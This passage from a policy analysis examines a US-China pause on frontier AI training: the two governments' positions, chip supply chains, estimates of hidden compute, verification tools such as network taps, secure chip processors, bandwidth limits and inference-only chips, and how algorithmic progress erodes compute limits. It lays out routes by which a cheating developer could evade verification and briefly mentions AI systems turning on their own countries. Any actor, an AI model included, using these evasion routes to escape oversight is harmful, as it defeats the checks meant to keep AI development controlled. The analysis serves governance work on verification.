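Real countries can also pause for a while and start again, so it matters how far ahead the leader is. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both periods are much shorter than the decades they think alignment might need. They do not know how long a developer that caught up would then take to reach superintelligence.

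More recent estimates of China's lag depend on whether people are measuring chips or AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and lead official for relations with China, said on November 20 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending US export controls, so he had a reason to present them as working. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

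Both men may be right, since a country with inferior chips can still build good models by using more chips, renting better ones abroad, and copying what works elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks copying explains much of China's progress. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argues that slowing the United States would therefore slow China too. If American companies stopped advancing, a Chinese company that caught up with them would have to make further progress without a leader to copy.

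This makes a modest American slowdown look safer than it does from the six-month figure alone. It is much less reassuring about a ten-year pause, which would give a follower plenty of time to learn to lead.

### The American position

President Trump has rejected slowing down. The day after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington in September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and calls the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. In November he told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he may mean national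 rules that do not slow anyone down.

His officials treat the American lead as a safety measure. Bessent says American laboratories need to stay ahead because that is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The government is also trying to widen the gap with a November 16 rule that requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese companies cannot use them in data centers there. Companies based in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

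Financial incentives push the other way. China can buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under license, and Trump has suggested letting it buy the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. In the example's terms, his government behaves as if q were small and the prize for winning were large.

Some members of Congress disagree with Trump. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and not wait until 2027. Democratic gains in the midterm elections make restrictions on American companies more likely. But Congress cannot negotiate with China, so an agreement before January 2029 would require Trump to change his mind.

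### The Chinese position

Xi sounds more cautious than Trump. When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Global Times is a state newspaper, so this is the message Beijing wanted to send. His statement doesn't commit China to anything for now, but it would support a pause if Chinese leaders concluded that nobody could control more capable systems.

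China also wants a say in who makes the rules. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who supports talks with Washington but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in November that states should not stretch the idea of national security too far or put up technological barriers. El Balad reports that he also defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes. His remarks are a complaint about export controls, and a treaty restricting chips would draw the same objection unless the restrictions applied to Americans as well.

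Chinese commentary on American calls for a pause is suspicious of the motives behind them. In June, Anthropic published a report saying that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a response from Fudan University in Shanghai, points out that Anthropic had filed for its stock-market listing three days before the report, that a pause would make it harder for newcomers to compete, and that the company was reportedly helping the US National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations. The response also doubts that anyone could verify a halt, because developers can train models covertly in private data centers, and it argues that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities."

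The commentary is not a government statement, and it overstates Anthropic's request, which was for the option to pause, not an immediate halt. Much of its evidence of bad faith comes from Americans, including David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking protection from competitors. Such accusations between Americans can evidently make an American proposal less credible in China. Still, the commentary criticizes pauses led by companies, which it says are unlikely to work without enforcement by states, so it leaves room for an agreement between governments.

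China also has reason to fear losing the AI race. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Chinese and Russian leaders might expect a superintelligent American system to undermine their governments or assassinate them. That fear could make Beijing either want an agreement or race harder.

### The dialogue since September

The two governments have started talking about AI, but not about a pause. On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not on the agenda. The meeting was part of a round of trade talks, during which the two countries held their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

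After the summit later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which nearly match. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI in general. Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue but, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, "respects the US side's wording".

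The results since then are thin:

- In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the two sides were setting up the warning channel and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes him at length. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.
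- After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks.
- United Daily News' *China-US AI dialogue to begin* gave November 27 as the date of the next round. It is unclear whether that round took place.

Even the warning channel would take several steps to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to the job. Amodei's proposed law would require American companies to report such incidents. McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between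 the two countries allow.

The talks could still help later. Kokotajlo expects a real agreement to look less like a signed treaty and more like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when staff on both sides were in constant contact despite spying on each other. An incident channel would at least introduce some of the American and Chinese staff who would have to work together. But governments would share only what they chose to through the channel, and a pause depends on information that a cheating government would hide.

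### Would China welcome an enforced tie?

There is a simple argument that China should be easy to persuade. Suppose that a race is worth 8 to the leader and 2 to the follower, instead of 5 to each. The follower then prefers an enforced mutual pause, worth 6, however small the risk of catastrophe, q. The leader prefers the pause only if q is above about 1.9 percent. On this view the United States, as the leader, is the country that needs persuading, and China should accept as soon as Washington makes a serious offer.

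Kokotajlo sees a partial precedent in the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, where the leading power restrained itself to get a deal. He thinks the leader in AI has more reason to do the same, because a country's AI systems are much more likely to turn on it than its warheads are to go off by accident.

But none of the Chinese statements described above includes a request for such a tie. Beijing may not expect to lose. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while trying to develop their own chips, which looks like a long-term bet on catching up.

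Most of the designs would keep China behind the United States. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, American companies could keep using the better models they already have, while a Chinese company that tried to match them would break the limit on training. The hardwired pause would preserve the same gap and also stop China from making the training chips it is working hard to develop. Plan A, by contrast, deliberately lets other countries catch up to the frontier.

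A promise of access to American models might make up for the difference, but China has reason to doubt it. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. In the United States, opponents of a deal would attack it for letting China catch up.

Inspections could expose more secrets as AI moves into military work. The Fudan researchers note that the Pentagon agreed in May to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. An inspector who finds out what a chip is doing might also find out about a weapon or an intelligence operation. China would have to reveal how many advanced chips it has, which would show Washington where its export controls are failing. Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish nearly everything about their research, so that there are fewer secrets to steal. This would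 protect the agreement, but it would also give American methods to China.

Each side may also suspect the other of using a pause to gain an advantage. China may worry that a pause would let the United States lock in its lead just as China gets close, while the United States may worry that China would use the time to catch up by smuggling chips and copying models.

The simple argument therefore works only if the tie is real and China believes in it. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. In the Lawfare interview, he regrets that the Plan A scenario has almost nothing important happen before the deal with China, and says American rules would make a deal more likely. They would show, as a speech cannot, that Washington believes in the danger enough to risk part of its lead. If China did not respond, the United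 States would have lost some of that lead but could lift the rules. His team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

### Bringing in everyone else

An agreement between the United States and China would still leave other countries free to catch up, which Scher and colleagues estimate would take a couple of years. Their group, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, has described how the first members might persuade others to join. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for permitted uses, and poorer countries would get technical help and pay less of the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and could face sanctions and import bans on their AI services.

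Some governments already want more control over AI. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's response to the UN General Assembly in September, reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The UN secretary-general called for "responsible pacing". This falls some way short of a pause, but these governments would probably join a serious negotiation without being threatened.

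However, a country that stayed out of the pause could gain a lot. Its companies could sell AI services without the costs of compliance, and researchers who could no longer do frontier work at home might move there. Companies in member countries might also secretly send work there. The team proposes that members forbid their citizens and companies to fund or assist banned research anywhere in the world.

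The team's examples of pressure on holdouts, North Korea and Iran, are only partly encouraging, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. A similar failure with AI would be far worse, because the team believes a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. Its better argument is that a holdout would find advanced chips extremely hard to make, because production depends on a few companies in a few places.

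That dependence gives the countries involved a lot of bargaining power. ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is Dutch, and two of the three main makers of the memory those chips use are South Korean. El Balad's *China and the Netherlands agree on military AI* reports that in November the Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing that export controls were a Dutch decision and that a US bill to tighten limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China should not pass. A joint request from Washington and Beijing would be harder to refuse, because the Dutch would no longer have to choose between them. But ASML would lose sales in both countries, and the Dutch government might well ask for compensation.

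Taiwan is the hardest case. No pause can work without it, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, and Xi pressed Trump on the subject in Shenzhen. Beijing would be reluctant to sign anything that treated Taiwan as a state, but Taiwan could join under the name Chinese Taipei. It already uses that name in APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum that brought the two presidents to Shenzhen. Taiwan would be reluctant to admit inspectors who answer to Beijing. American or international inspectors might solve that problem, if China trusted them.

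## Finding the chips and checking how they are used

Inspectors would have to start at the chip factories, above all in Taiwan, because new chips arrive so fast that any count of existing chips soon goes out of date. *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs (the AI chips it makes for Google), or about 150,000 a week.

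### Controlling new production

Fabrication plants, or fabs, need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits onto silicon, and only ASML makes these machines. Fithian told Nautilus that a single German company makes the mirrors inside them. The processors that fabs make with these machines also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the main memory makers.

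Some of these companies could stop production much sooner than others. TSMC could keep printing chips with the machines it has if ASML stopped selling new ones, but without new memory, production of AI chips would end once the memory makers' customers had used up their stocks. A pause that has to take effect within months therefore needs inspectors in the fabs and memory plants. Control of lithography matters more over the following years, because it prevents anyone from building a rival fab. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that he expects ASML to be the tightest limit on AI computing by 2030.

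China has come closest to a complete supply chain of its own. According to Fithian, it can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs components from abroad. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI chips with older machines. PauseAI says these chips are about three years behind and many are faulty. The faulty chips raise the cost of each working one, but a government that badly wants a few hundred thousand working chips can pay it.

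SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year. Those processors would still need high-bandwidth memory, which China is also well behind in making. But IFP reports that Huawei stockpiled both memory and unfinished processors before earlier export controls took effect, and it could do so again while diplomats were negotiating a pause. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that export controls can slow China's chipmakers but not stop them.

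So China is a long way from replacing the whole supply chain, but a pause couldn't depend on denying China parts for ten years. SMIC and Huawei would have to admit inspectors, just as TSMC would. A secret fab would still be possible. Fithian thinks it would be very hard for a country to build its own supply chain covertly while a rival's intelligence agencies were looking for it. He is probably right, since a fab is a huge building full of specialized machines that very few companies can supply or repair.

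### Tracing the chips already sold

Most existing chips should be easy to find because they belong to a few companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the case for Plan A, say that about 99 percent of the world's capacity is in large data centers that their owners could declare.

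For the rest, investigators could begin with paper records. Fithian points out that a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will tell the tax authorities, because otherwise it loses a large deduction. It leaves further records when it resells the chips or writes them off. This is a good argument about ordinary companies, but it doesn't work for smugglers or for a government department that pays no tax.

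Electricity use also reveals large sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, which a power company would notice. Satellite images can help find the buildings, but they don't show how many chips are inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis and found that company announcements did not always match the construction visible from above.

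*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to track chips from the factory onward rather than rely on discovering secret data centers. Many small sites may be able to train a model together, and each could be hard to spot. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

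Chips could eventually report their own locations by answering signals from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second, for example, proves that the chip is within 150 kilometers of the server. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Current chips probably don't protect their keys well enough to stop a determined government from extracting them.

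Smuggling suggests that governments cannot yet trace chips well. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for fewer than half of those. Legal exports are also hard to follow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the United States will struggle to audit the H200s it licenses once they are in China.

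If China joined a pause, chips would be easier to trace, because inspectors could compare Nvidia's sales records with what they found in Chinese data centers. Beijing would have to admit to owning chips it was not supposed to have, and an amnesty might make that easier. But Beijing could also decide that the smuggled chips were the best ones to hide.

### How much computing power could stay hidden?

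*AI 2040* estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would combine customer records from chip designers and fabs with searches for large data centers.

They could not know that they had found 98.5 percent without knowing the total, and public estimates are much too rough for that. Epoch's range for the Google-designed chips that Google owns runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. For China, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted the supply of chips, while a companion article used demand for AI services to estimate the total. Both reached about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten. Governments with access to factory records could make far better estimates, at least for factories that had kept honest records.

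The missing 1.5 percent is easier to judge as a number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.6-fold again, it will reach about 52 million at the end of 2026.

Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Those chips were probably newer than the H100. If each did 2.3 times as much work as an H100, as Google's TPUv7 does, the run used the equivalent of at least 230,000 H100s. The table shows how long various hidden stocks of chips would take to repeat the run.

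| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat the Astra run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent of the world's chips, end of 2025 | 300,000 | 3 to 5 months |
| 1.5 percent of the world's chips, end of 2026 | 780,000 | 5 to 8 weeks |
| 1.5 percent of China's chips, from ChinaTalk's estimate | 42,000 | 22 to 33 months |
| All chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, Epoch's median | 660,000 | 6 to 9 weeks |

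These times assume the hidden chips would work together as well as the ones in Texas. Chips spread across several secret sites would be slower, and a developer would need more computing for experiments before the main run.

The world figures are less alarming than they look, because nobody would control all of the world's missing chips. A secret Chinese project could use only those that China had hidden. With 1.5 percent of China's stock, the project would need two or three years to repeat one American training run from 2026. If China also hid every smuggled chip, the project would need a couple of months. Whether the 98.5 percent estimate holds for China's own stock, where the records are worst, therefore matters much more than whether it holds worldwide.

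A search for hidden chips that is good enough for Plan A may not be good enough for a pause. In the *AI 2040* scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with a world stock of about 200 million in early 2029. Under Plan A, companies in the declared data centers keep improving their models for several years, so the covert project falls further behind. If a pause stopped those improvements, a covert project with the same chips would only have to pass a fixed level of capability to take the lead. How long it would then take to become dangerous is a separate question.

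### Checking what the declared chips are doing

Governments would next have to ensure that nobody used the chips they had found for forbidden training. Most chips are already in large data centers, so governments could probably open many of those centers to the other side's auditors and move only the chips scattered elsewhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one tapping the network cables and the other sensing things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should provide its own evidence, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

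Several of these methods contribute to what researchers call compute accounting. A data center declares what every chip did and when. Inspectors check a sample of the declared work, then add up the unexplained hours. The site passes if those hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

How accurate the accounts must be depends on where governments set the limit. A run like Astra's would occupy most of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s for months, so small errors in the accounts could not hide it. Scher and colleagues propose a far stricter limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If inspectors could not account for 1 percent of that site's work in a month, the missing work would equal about seven hours on all its chips, enough to exceed this limit. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to oversee the use of thousands of chips for several months, but two thousand H100s working at half their rated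 speed would cross the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days.

Inspectors also need to check the declared work without learning what is in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The taps compute a hash of the passing data, which is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data changes but does not reveal it. The operator keeps the data. When an auditor later asks for the data behind a fingerprint, the operator cannot substitute other data, because its fingerprint would not match.

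*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes the next step, in which a small group of isolated computers would rerun a random sample of the recorded work and compare the results. The sample can be small because, if one record in a hundred is false, a check of 500 random records will miss all the false ones less than 1 percent of the time. But computers sometimes give slightly different answers to the same question because they round numbers in a different order, so inspectors need a way to tell these differences from false declarations.

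*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates the upfront cost of taps at the edge of a data center at less than 0.01 percent of the data center's total cost. Taps on the traffic between chips inside the data center would probably have to be rolled out gradually, because that traffic is much heavier. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial verification hardware in Plan A would cost less than $10 billion in total, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Companies already spend far more than that on computing.

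Scher and Thiergart describe two more mechanisms. The first limits the bandwidth between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to everything outside, which is enough to send text but not the much larger updates that training requires. The second is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor attached to an AI chip that can inspect the chip's memory or cut its connections. A surrounding enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

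The table below compares these methods, drawing mainly on Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it can detect or prevent | How ready it is | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Chips that owners have hidden on site, added or removed | Inspectors could start now | The size and layout of data centers, including military ones |
| Location checks by chips | Chips outside their declared area | Needs new or added hardware with safer keys | Rough locations |
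| Security features in chips | Forbidden programs, through logs of each chip's activity | Simple versions are common, but a government could probably defeat them | Models, code and data, if the protection fails |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Closest to ready at the edge of a data center, harder inside | Customers' data and company secrets, unless the tap releases only fingerprints |
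| Power sensors and repeated samples | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Unsolved technical problems; needs computers that both sides trust | Sampled code and data, if those computers leak |
| Bandwidth limits | Training spread over many groups of chips | Probably a small change to existing equipment | Very little, since nobody needs to see the code |
| FlexHEG processors | Memory contents that do not fit the declared work | In 2024, one version looked less than two years from a tested design | The contents of a chip's memory, if someone breaks into the processor |
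| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that employees know about | Nearly ready | Whatever an employee reports, within limits set by the program |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Ready, apart from reliable lie detection | Technical secrets and employees' private lives |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Already in use | Potentially anything, without the other side's consent |

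The methods that are ready now mostly require more trust or more intrusion than those still being developed. Inspectors can start work immediately, but they have to walk through the data centers. Devices that check a chip's work while revealing almost nothing about it need more development. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can use physical access in place of the missing technology. Governments could also order some data centers to switch off, since it is much easier to verify that a chip is idle than that it is doing something harmless. Shutdowns would make a pause more expensive for companies that still had customers to serve.

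In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods needed years of development. In 2025 Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but warned that a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress. *AI 2040* allows one to two years to get its verification system ready. In August 2026 Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reported that researchers had mostly agreed on a minimum workable system, using devices that can be added to existing data centers and don't require either country to trust the other's chips. The researchers had not yet published the details.

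Two years therefore seems possible if governments start paying for the work now, but that leaves little time to fix or replace a design that fails its first serious test. Fithian also expects the tools to need some time, but is reassured by the size of the violation they would have to catch. That is reasonable for the next Astra, but much less so if governments choose limits as low as Scher and colleagues want.

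None of the devices can monitor a chip that inspectors have not found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes this point about secret data centers and adds that running a model takes relatively few chips, so a check on inference would need to cover virtually all chips. To find hidden sites, governments would have to rely on records, intelligence and informants. A project large enough to matter would need engineers, technicians and electricians, any of whom might reveal it, though Baker and colleagues caution that the success of whistleblower programs depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are.

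### How an inference-only chip would work

Under the hardwired pause, inference-only chips would reduce the need to watch every chip. During inference, data moves through a model only from input to output. Training adds a pass in the opposite direction, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations needed for training and specialize in those needed for inference.

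It is hard to make a chip that can run AI models (inference) but not train them, because both tasks consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A chip that can multiply any tables a programmer gives it can be used to train a model, though perhaps slowly. Designing a chip for inference does not prevent this. Nvidia optimized its H20 for inference, yet IFP reports that Tencent installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

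Designers therefore have to remove something that training needs. The most drastic option is to build the parameters into the chip. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that encodes them in the layout of the chip's metal wires, so that nobody can change them after manufacture. The chip would still need ordinary memory to keep track of the text it was working on. Every new model would require a new chip, which would matter less during a pause, but the owner could never fix a dangerous flaw discovered in an existing model.

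A more flexible chip would run only models with an approved digital signature. Holliday suggests that inference-only chips could be limited in this way to models that had passed safety standards. Owners could then replace a faulty model with a corrected one. But someone would have to guard the signing key for ten years, and the governments would have to agree on who could use it.

Limits on connections could make either design safer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a proposal to restrict communication outside an authorized group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second. Customers would barely notice the limit, because a thousand-word answer is only a few kilobytes. A full update for a model with a trillion parameters is about 2 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter, and would take more than half an hour to send. Sending one at every step of a 100,000-step training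 run would take over six years.

However, researchers are developing methods that share updates much less often. If chips shared updates only once every hundred steps, those six years would shrink to about three weeks. Start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though the largest of these models is a hundredth the size of the one in the example. Nobody has published a calculation of what bandwidth would block frontier training while leaving legitimate scientific computing alone. A limit on connections is a useful obstacle, but it shouldn't replace inspections.

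Chips with built-in limits of this kind do not exist yet. According to the same paper, new hardware usually takes years to design and make, and longer to replace what people already own. Until then, existing chips would need all the monitoring described above. A hardwired pause would therefore start as an ordinary monitored one and have to rely on the less mature technology for its first few years.

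Chipmakers clearly have customers for better inference, so demand, at least, should not be an obstacle. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of Epoch's data, reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, much faster than raw computing capacity. Epoch rates Nvidia's GB300 at eight times the capacity of the older H200 for this work, although in a test with one model it reached only about half of what Epoch had predicted. But much of the improvement comes from faster memory and connections, which also help with training.

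### When running a model is part of training it

Reinforcement learning makes it difficult to separate training from inference. In this kind of post-training, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and only adjusting the parameters is training in the narrow sense.

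An inspector who sees a chip running an approved model cannot tell from the chip whether the answers will go to a customer or a training program. A developer with plenty of permitted inference would also need fewer hidden chips for training. If producing attempts takes 80 percent of the computing in such a run, and declared chips do that part, 42,000 hidden chips could support as large a run as 210,000 hidden chips doing all the work.

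The approved-model rule helps more here than the restriction on operations. In reinforcement learning, the developer normally uses the adjusted model to produce the next round of attempts, and a chip that runs only approved models would not load the adjusted one. The declared chips could still produce answers from the old model, which might be useful for training a new one, but they could not be used for the full cycle. A chip that could run any model and lacked only the operations for adjusting parameters would help a cheat much more.

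Governments could also control where the answers go. For instance, the inference requirement suggested by the AI Futures Project could set a minimum share of answers that must go to outside customers. Taps at the edge of each data center could help check this, and compute accounting could show whether the site had produced many more answers than it delivered. A company could still invent customers, so auditors would also have to sample the customers, which would mean looking into the private business of people who had nothing to do with the treaty.

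*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that governments may need. The hardwired pause works best against large pre-training runs. To restrict post-training, it needs stricter checks on existing chips and on how approved models are used. It would do little to stop people from running a dangerous model trained before the pause, because inference-only chips are built to run finished models efficiently.

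## Stopping research from eroding the limits

Even if inspectors found every chip and nobody trained a model above the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would weaken every year as algorithms and data improved. Better chips don't reduce the number of operations a training run needs, but they make the run cheaper and easier to hide. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as computing, although they concede restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

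### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Researchers measure this kind of progress by how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Suppose a frontier model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is 500 times the proposed limit. Once efficiency had improved 500-fold, a developer could train an equally capable model without breaking the limit. That would take about 5.7 years if efficiency tripled each year, 3.5 years if it increased sixfold each year, and 1.5 years if it increased 60-fold each year.

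GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Fithian's estimate of its chips and training time implies 1.2 to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the chips ran at half their rated speed. That would add about a year at the threefold annual rate.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covers the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a higher central estimate of sixfold a year. They put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability, used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves capability, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. However, one Llama family implies a rate of fourfold a year, and another implies twentyfold.

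The 60-fold rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracked the smallest training run to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. It is an average that depends on how the author weighted each level, and the median was 16-fold.

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because followers can train on the answers of leading models, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. During a pause, the old frontier models would still be in use, so developers could keep training on their answers. Distillation could bring a small model close to the old frontier, but it would not take any model past that point.

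| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 5.7 (1.5 to 15) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 3.5 (1.6 to never) |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 2.7 (1.6 to 9) |
| MIRI, author's forecast for the next year | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 2.1 (1.2 to 9) |
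| MIRI, weighted average for 2023–2025 | 60 times | Median 16 | 1.5 |

Other summaries give estimates near the lower end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three separate estimates of 3 to 4 times, one of them a guess by Amodei. The ranges are wide because outsiders rarely know how much compute a company used, and because models soon get nearly full marks on any test researchers might use to compare them over time.

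Governments could lower the limit each year to keep pace, but these figures are too uncertain to show whether they should halve it or cut it by 98 percent. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed 7.2-fold. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate, and another such jump might come with little warning.

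### Better chips

Hardware improves more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) takes Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip performance, to mean a 32-fold gain in ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year. Even that would matter over a long pause. Sixteen H100s need two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but sixteen chips with 32 times the performance would need only about three weeks. The draft agreement counts H100-equivalents, so one such chip would be twice what a person may own outside a monitored facility.

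More efficient chips also draw less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data center harder to notice. The draft would therefore ban research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. Its council could also cap the number of chips that factories make each year.

Research on chips would probably be easier to restrict than research on algorithms, which can be a few lines of code. Chip designers depend on specialized software from a few companies, such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, and need a factory to make what they design. Inspectors could also take new chips apart to check whether they had improved.

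### Would a compute freeze slow research by itself?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a freeze on compute should slow the progress that erodes the freeze. How much it slows that progress depends on whether useful ideas need large experiments.

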